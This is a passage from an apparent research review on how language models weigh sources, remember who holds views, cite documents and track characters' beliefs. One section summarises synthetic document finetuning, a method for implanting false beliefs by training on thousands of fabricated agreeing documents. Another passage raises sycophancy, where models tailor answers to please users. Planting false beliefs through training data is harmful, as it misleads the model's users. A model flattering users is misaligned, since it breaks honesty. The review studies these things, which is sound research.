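Each alias in that experiment had only one definition, so the two tags never contradicted each other. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on conflicting accounts of what 60 invented chatbots do, attributed to two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a named source, each of which agreed with one outlet. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these descriptions that agreed with it. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

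| Reliability of TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The figures are averages over five training runs. Even when TechNews was right only three times out of four, the model followed it almost every time. When neither outlet was more reliable, the model followed each roughly half the time.

This test was easy in one respect, because the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to behave the way the more reliable outlet had described, their early results were inconclusive. The test also required only a single account of each chatbot, not what BusinessNews had reported, so it doesn't show whether BusinessNews's version survived as a separate claim or TechNews's version displaced it.

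### Newspapers, novels and spelling mistakes

Most real documents don't come with a reliability label, but their style can be a clue. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two biographies of each that disagreed on every fact: birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They used a different style for each biography and worded it five different ways. They then trained Llama-2-7B on both versions and compared the probabilities it gave to short statements of the conflicting facts.

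| Styles compared | Facts on which the model favoured the first style's version |
|---|---|
| Newspapers and novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports and novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers and social media | 60.7% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers and scientific reports | 50.3% |

On average, the models preferred the newspaper version to the novel version by 63.9% to 36.1%. The newspaper version's share ranged from 55.0% for employers to 80.1% for birth dates. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media, and two Chinese models showed the same preference when the researchers repeated the test in Chinese.

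Li and colleagues tested whether the newspaper version had won because the short test statements sounded more like newspapers than novels. When they rewrote the statements in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won, with 64.8%. If the model had linked each version to its style, it should have treated the novelistic wording as evidence that a novelist was speaking and shifted towards the novel's version. On average there was no such shift, although the results for individual facts moved a lot in both directions. Style seems to have affected which version the model learned better, but not to have served as a cue for retrieving either one.

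Li and colleagues suggest that models come to favour styles whose claims usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they wrote conflicting biographies for two groups of invented newspapers, beginning each with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported one group's version or the other's. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, so it could choose between them only by how often each group had been supported elsewhere. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference. When nine out of ten supported one group, the model favoured that group's claims about the remaining people as well.

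The model could learn subtler cues too. In one version, every biography cited the same publication, and the only difference was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model still came to favour the better-supported range.

The same method changed the preference for newspapers over novels. When the neutral biographies supported both styles equally, the preference disappeared, and when they supported the novels nine times out of ten, it reversed. This shows that agreement with other documents can create or remove a preference during later training. The original preference for formal writing probably arose the same way during pretraining, but these results don't prove it.

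Agreement among sources is a poor guide to truth when many of them make the same mistake. Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for correct mathematics over errors that all followed one rule. Outlets that repeat the same falsehood could therefore gain a model's trust by agreeing with each other. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings.

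### Thousands of documents that agree

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested in *Believe It or Not* whether documents implant a false belief more easily when they cite credible people. They found little difference, though all the results above suggest that such citations should help.

Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose one claim. They first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then turned it into imitation news articles, academic papers, textbooks and other documents, and revised each one. In the main experiments, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F.

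The researchers measured belief depth, which they defined as how far the claim generalises, how well it survives challenge, and how closely its internal representation resembles that of genuine knowledge. For example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

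Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implanted many of the 24 false claims deeply. The models used these claims in tasks that mentioned them only indirectly, and often defended them in debate. Stating a claim in the prompt also affected the models' answers, but the effect faded when the models were challenged. Directly editing the relevant weights worked poorly throughout.

SDF worked less well on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The model seems to have kept both the implanted claim and the ordinary one, and the task affected which one it used. Similarly, in one answer about cakes, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F, so it had kept the rival claim as something that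 people say.

Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most SDF claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. But in a smaller model, probes trained specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones, mainly false versions of recent events. Even so, the model may not have disbelieved the claims these probes caught. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on that.

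To test whether credibility matters, Slocum and colleagues wrote several versions of the documents. One named only well-known, credible people and institutions, another used fictional but believable ones, and a third removed all affiliations and other marks of credibility. These changes made practically no difference to the model's belief. Stating the claim clearly and directly did help, as did making the documents consistent with the description of the imagined world.

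### Why credible names made so little difference

The 40,000 documents all agreed, which may have been more than enough to produce belief whoever was cited. Belief typically emerged with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so even if less credible names had halved each document's effect, the remaining effect would have matched that of 20,000 documents. But this can't be the full explanation, because belief fell on some of the same tests when the researchers replaced technical language with everyday language. Those tests could therefore have shown a drop.

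The lack of contrast is probably more important. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Berglund and colleagues, and Li and colleagues each gave a single model two kinds of source with different records or rival claims. Each SDF model saw only one version of the documents, all making the same claim, so it had no rival source in them to compare with the credible one. A fairer comparison would train a single model on equal numbers of documents in which well-known institutions recommend 450°F and unknown bloggers recommend 400°F.

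Consistency may matter more than reputation. On Li and colleagues' account, a source gains trust by agreeing with other documents, and in SDF every source agrees with thousands of them. Under those conditions, the model came to trust even novels. Slocum and colleagues' results also fit this account, since they found that contradictions between the documents and the imagined world weakened the implanted belief.

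Pretraining may also have taught models more about which styles to trust than about which names to trust. The random tags and invented outlets worked after training had shown the model how reliable each one was, whereas SDF relied on what the model already associated with well-known institutions. Accurate and inaccurate documents alike cite Harvard professors, so a famous name in the middle of a document may be weak evidence that its claims are true. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that even when a prompt names the source, models are more sensitive to its popularity than to its reliability. Style runs through a whole document, and the revision that did weaken belief changed the documents' style. However, that revision also made the documents more generic, and the biggest drop came on a test that confronts the model with highly technical text.

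These explanations are compatible, and together they suggest that source cues matter most when about as many sources support each side and the model has already seen evidence of which sources are reliable. Credentials probably matter much less when they appear in a large set of documents that all agree.

### Labelling documents with their web addresses

The experiments so far all used small, artificial training datasets. In ordinary pretraining, the most widely available source label is the web address, which developers usually discard. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) suggests that keeping it could help. When seven-eighths of the training data was junk, a model stored much less useful knowledge, but adding a special marker to the start of the useful documents reduced the damage. The paper argues that models can learn which websites are rich in knowledge without being told.

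*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real web pages. For the first 90% of training, each document was preceded by its website's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. The last 10% left the domain out so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally. The normal model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding domains reduced the data needed by a third.

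Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that addresses speed up training, but their model's scores hardly improved (46.9% against 46.7%) unless the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%). Perhaps the longer prompt gives the model more text from which to infer what kind of document it is in. They couldn't reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' exact recipe, perhaps because they used different data and benchmarks.

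They also tried labelling documents with quality scores or with topics and formats, and neither helped. This is odd if addresses help by indicating which documents are good, since a quality score does that more directly. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the labels had been too coarse. The dataset had already excluded low-scoring documents, so rounding the remaining scores to whole numbers left only three levels. More detailed scores and topics did help.

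| Label before each document | Average on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score, to a tenth of a point | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

The words in an address don't seem to be essential. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string and got the same average, 56.7%. Telling the model which documents belong together was apparently enough. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups, or may just organise what it reads better, without any notion of quality. The random-string result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a model could learn which strings mark useful documents, much as Pythia learned about the random tags. Full addresses also reveal some of the content, since the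 end often names the page's subject. *Beyond URLs* attributes part of the faster fall in training loss to this.

### Faster learning without a record of the source

Better benchmark scores don't show that a model retains the source of what it learned. The benchmarks test for generally accepted answers, so a model could use a source's address to learn a fact more efficiently and then lose the link between the two, as seems to have happened with Pythia and its tags.

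When the address comes before the document, training doesn't reward the model for predicting the address. The model learns to predict text from an address, not to name the address where it read a claim. *Beyond URLs* put the address after the document and trained the model to predict it, but this raised the benchmark average only from 46.7% to 46.8%. Learning to identify a document's source is evidently different from learning facts faster.

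The addresses have a lasting effect on the model. When Gao and colleagues put the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board, before common-sense questions, their model got 53.6% of them right. With the address of a trivia website, it got 60.9%. The model had learned something about how text from the two sites differs, but it could have done so without storing what either site had claimed. An address that the researchers made up, factquizmaster.com, also improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions, and that improvement can't have come from claims published there.

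## What does a model remember about who holds a view and where a fact came from?

A model could remember which person or group holds a view, and it could also remember which document it learned a fact from. Who holds a view is ordinary knowledge about the world. For example, a model can learn that Donald Trump opposes higher taxes on the wealthy because many documents state his view outright. Pretraining rarely teaches a model which document a fact came from, because a page about helium, for instance, doesn't keep repeating its own title.

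The conflicting biographies could lead to either kind. If a newspaper reports that B says the woman was born in Toronto, a model can learn this the way it learns anything else about B. If the biography B wrote only says that the woman was born in Toronto, the model has to connect that sentence to a byline that may be several pages away.

### What models know about people's views

In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected US public figures' stances from the website OnTheIssues. They kept only the stances that two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, could state correctly, which left 2,178 stances held by 261 people. Because they discarded the rest, the count doesn't show how often models are right. A model could also guess many of the answers from a politician's party.

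One of their examples shows how a model can retain a person's view without having good evidence for it. They edited Mistral's weights to make it output that Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to own guns. The edited model generated that claim, but also generated that she advocates gun control and co-authored a Senate bill in 2016 to ban assault weapons. Harris didn't join the Senate until January 2017, so at least part of the model's evidence for her real view was wrong.

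Models' information about politicians may also reflect the politicians' reputations more than their voting records. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions* (2023) reports that a model's placement of US senators on an ideological scale was a better predictor of how people perceive them than DW-NOMINATE, a standard score that political scientists calculate from lawmakers' votes.

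### An axis from left to right

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for knowledge of politicians' ideology inside Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna, each with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 politicians from the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021), giving the politician's name but not the party. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head (1,024 in Llama-2) to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

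They trained the probes on half of the politicians and tested them on the other half. In each model, the predictions from the best head had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Averaging the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When they shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation was only about 0.15.

Much of that 0.85 could come from party alone. If two parties are the same size and don't overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each at random will score 0.75. Under the same assumptions, a score of 0.87 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.5 within each party. The models seem to encode some information about who is a moderate, but less than one might infer from the overall score.

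The probes might also have picked up memorised DW-NOMINATE scores, which are public. To check, Kim and colleagues applied the same probes, without retraining, to prompts that asked for a statement from each of 400 news outlets. The predictions correlated with published ratings of the outlets' slant at 0.80 for Llama-2, 0.76 for Mistral and 0.72 for Vicuna. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores to memorise, so the models apparently place politicians and outlets on a common scale.

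This scale tracks whose view the model is currently writing. When Mistral wrote an essay on both sides of the immigration debate, the probe gave liberal readings during the arguments for immigration and conservative ones during the arguments against it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, found with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. A random Republican tweet scored higher than a random Democratic one about 93.5% of the time. Separating the tweets is closer to inferring an unnamed author, although it would be easy when they mention a party or its slogans.

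The models also use the direction when they write. Kim and colleagues pushed the activations of the most predictive heads along it while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and gun control. Stronger pushes to the right gave more conservative text. The correlation between the push and the text's slant was 0.61 in Llama-2 and about 0.4 in the other two models.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models have something like a variable for the type of speaker, which the mixture formula needs, but they don't show that models store claims speaker by speaker. The researchers measured the slant of the statements, not whether they matched anything the politicians had said. A model could make up a plausible view for a senator from the senator's position on the axis, and it would be wrong about senators who break with their party on that issue.

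### The same question in another language

Countries that claim the same territory often have different languages, so the language of a question can be a clue to the source. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) tested whether the language of a question affects models' answers. Their dataset, BorderLines, covers 251 disputed territories. They asked which country each one belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages, using 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages. In one example, a model assigned Ceuta to Spain when asked in Spanish or English, and to Morocco when asked in Arabic.

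The dataset lists a single controlling country for 161 of the territories. GPT-4 named that country more often when the question was in the country's own language. The bias score is the difference between the rates in the two languages, as a percentage of the lower rate.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Named the controlling country, asked in its language | Named it, asked in a rival claimant's language | Bias score |
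|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the likeliest country | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6 |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2 |
| Answer as a citizen of the country whose language this is | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8 |

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models still tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), only two of 17 models, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5.2, got perfect scores on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty in both Chinese and English. But Qwen3 Max, a Chinese model, scored zero out of ten in both, so the prompt's language doesn't always change the score.

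The largest recent test is in Chupilkin's *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026). GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model rated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 answers. Chupilkin's score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it ranges from −100 (most pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (most pro-Russian).

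Averaged over the three models, the answers leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but by different amounts. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Countries in whose languages the models gave relatively pro-Russian answers also tended to have more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to have given Ukraine less aid relative to GDP (−0.71 across 41 donors).

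The weakest lean, −27, was in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Some of the variation may come from weak language ability rather than politics, because a model that is weak in a language might give middling ratings to everything, which would move the balance towards zero. That can't plausibly explain the 25-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian, which are both widely written.

### Filed by holder, or fitted to the audience?

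These results have at least two possible explanations. A model may treat Russian text as a sign of a Russian source, and so give more weight to what Russian sources say. Or it may infer that the user is Russian and give answers a Russian user would like, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch connect their results to sycophancy.

Their own data give some reason to doubt that sycophancy is the main cause. The 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM model, which had only learned to predict text, named the controlling country 71.6% of the time in that country's language and 36.9% of the time in rival languages. BLOOMZ, a version further trained to follow instructions, did so 67.1% and 48.9% of the time. The gap was larger in BLOOM, the model not trained to help users. But most Russian text is written by Russian speakers for Russian speakers, so a model that only predicts text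 rarely needs to separate the author from the audience.

A better test would vary the language and the person independently. For example, an experimenter could ask in Ukrainian what the Russian government says about Crimea, or have a user who writes in English mention being Russian. The citizen instruction in BorderLines always paired the language with the matching country.

GPT-4's caveats are better evidence than its changing answers that it retains information about who holds a view. When asked about Crimea in Russian, it named Russia but noted the international recognition of Ukraine's claim, and when asked in Ukrainian, it named Ukraine and called the annexation illegal. At least in Russian, it evidently had the rival claim and some information about who supports it. The language of the question affected which claim it gave as its own answer.

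### Why pretraining rarely teaches where a fact came from

Ordinary pretraining does much less to encourage document memory. Even a model whose training text includes web addresses is rarely trained to name them, and a well-known fact appears in thousands of documents, so there is no single source to remember. The main exceptions are texts that name their sources, such as scientific papers with references. A model can learn from these that a certain paper made a certain claim, but it does so through other people's descriptions of the paper, the same way it learns a senator's views.

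Training leaves some trace of when a model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of people under invented aliases, one set after another. A linear probe distinguished aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases not used to train the probe. In a version with two sets, the model itself correctly reported which set an alias came from about 80% of the time after some extra training.

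Another result from the same paper is more relevant to conflicting biographies. The researchers included every person in both of two training stages, with different questions in each, and tried to detect which stage had contained a particular question. Accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the signal disappeared after further training on mixed data. So the strong trace seems to be linked to the person rather than to the individual training example. Both biographies describe the same woman, so only the weak trace could help to separate them.

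### Training a model to cite its documents

Developers can try to train a model to remember which document a fact came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100,000 synthetic documents. Each document contained a few facts about two to four invented people and had its own identifier, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", made from the first three letters of each person's surname.

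The researchers then instruction-tuned the model to answer questions and cite the identifier of the document containing the answer, using questions about only half of the documents. They tested it on questions about the other half (the out-of-domain test), so it had to cite documents that were in its earlier training data but that it had never been trained to cite.

The identifier's position made a big difference. A single identifier at the start or end of each document worked badly on the out-of-domain test. Khalifa and colleagues think the model links an identifier at the end to the whole document, while each question is about a single fact. When they repeated the identifier after every sentence, the model's first choice of document was right for 47.3% of the questions it answered correctly.

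The method also worked with random eight-digit identifiers, which reveal nothing about a document's contents. The model could not work these out from the surname in the question, as it might have done with the earlier identifiers, but it was still right 39.8% of the time. It had evidently learned links between facts and documents, though it could choose only from identifiers that existed in its training data.

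Creating these links by repeating the identifiers increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order. A method that added less text to each document put the identifier once at the end and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it, but this made every answer longer. However, the model with repeated identifiers answered more out-of-domain questions correctly than one trained without identifiers (88.8% against 80.9%).

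Tracing facts to real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used titles as identifiers for Wikipedia articles, ordinary web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents. It compared two training methods. Passive indexing adds the title at the end of each document. Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that restate the facts in many ways and train the model to go from title to fact and from fact to title. The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct.

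| Model and training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, citation practice only | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, passive indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, active indexing | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4.1, three examples in the prompt | 23.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |

Active indexing needed about seven times as much synthetic text as original text, and most of the model's citations were still wrong. But accuracy was still rising at sixteen times the original amount, so it could probably go higher.

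A model can answer questions accurately without citing the right sources. GPT-4.1's answers to the questions about scientific papers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, yet none of its citations matched the right paper. The comparison with Qwen is somewhat unfair, because the researchers could limit Qwen's citations to real titles but not GPT-4.1's. A paper other than the one counted as correct might also have supported the same answer.

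### Recalled or reconstructed?

A model may cite a document correctly without remembering it. Most Wikipedia articles are named after their subject, so a model that answers a question about the Eiffel Tower can guess the title "Eiffel Tower". This helps explain why Qwen got 20% of its Wikipedia citations right with no indexing. When titles are less predictable, guessing can produce a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which 86% to 91% of chatbots' references were fabricated.

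Researchers tested how much their trained model relied on guessing by ranking all 6,822 titles of invented documents by similarity to each question and its answer. When the right title was among the most similar, 55.9% of citations were correct. When many other titles were more similar, 40.0% were still correct. So the model used clues from the title when it could, but it also had links between facts and titles that guessing can't explain.

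Recognising a document is also easier than remembering that it taught a particular fact. With passive indexing, a model shown the full text of an invented document could name its title 27.0% of the time, and more passes over the same data raised this to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, its accuracy at naming the source fell from 7.8% to 6.0% with the same extra passes.

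Models' reports about their sources can be hard to interpret even when there are only two possible sources. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which models reported whether an answer had come from a document in the prompt or from their own knowledge. The paper identifies an internal state that these reports depend on, but leaves open whether that state encodes which source the model used or just which evidence was available.

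Researchers can also trace an answer from outside the model by estimating which training documents influenced it. In *Large Language Model Sourcing*, Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025) classify this as retrospective inference and note that its results are probabilistic. This kind of tracing could show that B's biography led to the answer "Toronto", but not that the model can tell B's claim from A's.

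### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test, a version of Pham and colleagues' experiment that uses named authors. Khalifa and colleagues put each fact in exactly one document, so no two documents disagreed about a fact. Berglund and colleagues had two named outlets that disagreed, but asked the model for only one account of each chatbot. *Fresh in memory* leaves contradictory training data to future work.

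The experiment would need two versions to separate the two kinds of memory. In one, the training text would name the source in the same sentence as each claim, as in "According to B, she was born in Toronto". In the other, B's name would appear only at the top of B's biography. In both, the experimenter would ask the model, in new wording, what each author says and what follows from those claims.

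The first version would probably work, because B's claim would be a fact about B, like a senator's stance on taxes. The second is harder to predict. Single identifiers failed in Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a byline is too far from most of the facts for a model to connect them. But their model had to go from a fact to its source. The question "Where was she born, according to B?" goes from the source to the fact, which is the order in which a model reads a document with a byline. A model might therefore answer that question correctly and still be unable to say who said she was born in Toronto, so the experiment should ask both questions.

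## How does a model keep speakers and their beliefs apart within one text?

Keeping sources apart should be much easier when their claims are in the prompt, because the model can refer back to the text when it processes the question. Researchers have traced how some models do this in very short stories.

### Two characters, two containers, two drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) created CausalToM, a dataset of simple stories named after theory of mind (ToM), the ability to work out what others think. In one story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt includes the rule that characters only know about things they did or saw. When asked what a character believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" for Carla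 and "unknown" for Bob.

Many models can't do this reliably. Prakash and colleagues tested 15, and only three scored above 80% both on these stories and on stories where one character can see the other: Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. Gemma-3-27B scored 53% and 39%, respectively. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models a different false-belief test. Only 34% were sensitive to what a character knew, and larger models were more sensitive.

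Attention heads can move information to a token only from earlier tokens, so the model processes the word "coffee" without access to the question that comes later.

The three models get around this with what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model puts copies of the same label in two places, next to information that might be useful later and at the token where the model needs that information. Attention matches the two copies and fetches the information, much as a computer program follows a pointer to an address in memory.

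For the question about Carla and the cup, this works as follows:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which records whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are each first, while Carla, the cup and coffee are each second.
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels "second character" and "second container" alongside "second drink". This binds the three together.
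3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt. They match the labels stored at "coffee", so attention fetches "second drink". (This is the binding lookback.)
4. The model uses "second drink" to find the token with that label, and fetches the word "coffee". (This is the answer lookback.)

The surprising part is step 3, in which the model retrieves the drink's place in the order before it retrieves the drink.

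### Testing each step

Prakash and colleagues tested the steps with activation patching, using 80 pairs of stories for each experiment. For the last two steps, the second story in each pair reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so that Carla came first and poured tea. They copied the last token's activation from the run on the second story into the run on the first.

In the later layers of Llama-3-70B, this patch changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, which isn't surprising, because by then the activation contains the answer. But in earlier layers, the same patch changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activation carries the label "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

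| Activations replaced in Llama-3-70B | Layers where this worked | Change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers, with the drinks held fixed | 20–34 | coffee to beer |
| Both drinks | 33–38 | coffee to beer |
| Last token | 34–52 | coffee to beer |
| Last token | after 56 | coffee to tea |

For the second row, the researchers reversed the two sentences without changing any words. They then gave "coffee" the activation it had when it came first, and "beer" the activation it had when it came second. The question still led the model to retrieve the drink marked as second, so it answered "beer".

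In a control for the first row's experiment, swapping the labels of the characters and containers changed the answer only if the researchers held the drinks' activations fixed. Otherwise the change reached both copies of the labels, which still matched each other, and the answer mostly stayed the same.

Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results. However, the researchers used only stories the models had answered questions about correctly, so the experiments show how models succeed at this task but not why they sometimes fail.

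### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the models handle this with a third lookback. The model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label, and when it reaches the question, it uses a copy of that label to fetch information about the character Bob can observe.

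To test this, they patched activations from a story where one character could see the other into a story where that character couldn't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did. This would be expected if the two places hold matching labels, since changing only one copy would break the match.

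The model probably fetches the observed character's ordering ID, but the researchers couldn't confirm this because the story had only two characters.

### Reading a character's false belief

Bob and Carla never disagree, because each either knows what is in a container or doesn't, so CausalToM tests whether models keep track of ignorance more than whether they keep conflicting claims apart. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories in which a character can be wrong. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The story has two versions, and Noor sees the swap in only one of them.

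The researchers followed each story with a statement about the milk and trained two linear probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. One probe predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and the other predicted whether Noor believed it. The first probe worked on many heads. The second did no better than chance on most heads, but its accuracy exceeded 80% on a group in the middle layers.

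That second result is more impressive than it may look. Whether Noor believes that the pitcher contains almond milk depends on a combination of two things: what the statement says and whether she saw the swap. If a head stored those as two separate directions, a linear probe couldn't combine them in the right way. The model had probably already worked out the combination. (Zhu and colleagues treat the first probe as reading the model's own belief, but the story states which milk is in the pitcher, so that probe may only track the narrator.)

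To check whether the model uses these representations, the researchers steered the most informative attention heads while it answered questions. They steered along a direction from a probe that picked out false statements that the character believes. Steering along a random direction made little difference.

| | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
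| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

The questions had two options, so Mistral's original 33% is worse than guessing. The model tended to answer with the real state of the world even when Noor couldn't have known it. Steering helped a lot, but the share of stories where DeepSeek answered both versions correctly barely changed. In DeepSeek, steering seems mostly to have pushed the model towards the false-belief answer, whether or not the character had seen what happened.

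### One place for the claim, another for whose claim it is

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for the part of a model's computation that separates a belief from reality. In a typical prompt, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is actually red. The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about what is true.

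Steele and colleagues first searched for a small set of directions in the activations that controls which colour the model gives for Anna's belief. The same directions controlled the answer about reality almost as well, with 87% to 95% of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. They call this set of directions the value slot. It holds a colour but doesn't determine whether that colour is Anna's belief or the truth.

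The model chooses between the true colour and the believed one at the end of the question, in what the researchers call a router. They took an activation from a prompt about someone's belief that a different object was, say, green, and inserted part of it into a question that the model would normally answer with the true colour. The answer changed to blue, the colour Anna believes in, rather than green, which suggests that the inserted part carried the choice to report a belief and not a specific colour. This happened in every test case, and it worked in the other direction too. The Lima test for the two biographers follows the same logic.

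The models also need these directions in normal use. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced its accuracy on reality from 100% to 2%.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the belief clause or the reality clause. However, the directions that controlled the answer at that point did not use this information, so a probe alone would have been misleading about where the model uses it.

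The router selects between belief and reality, not between Anna and Ben. CausalToM covers the choice between people, but its people don't contradict each other. A model could probably combine the two, using a name to pick out one of several conflicting claims, but the main experiments in both papers didn't test this. Steele and colleagues also used only a few sentence templates, and models without instruction tuning needed worked examples in the prompt.

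### When the user is the one who is wrong

When a prompt doesn't ask about anyone's belief, the models in that study mostly gave the true colour. This tendency to favour what is true also appears in models that can track beliefs in stories, and it is strongest when the belief is the user's.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, tested 24 models on KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions. In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether they hold it, so the right answer is always yes. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when the belief was true, but only 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Newer models averaged 95% on a third person's false beliefs, compared with 62.6% on the user's own.

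Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, retested the task on ten open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series from 2026. They found that models often judge whether the claim is true instead of answering the question they were asked. On false beliefs, responses that checked the facts were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Losing track of the speaker is an unlikely explanation for the errors, because the prompt has only one speaker, who stated the belief one sentence earlier.

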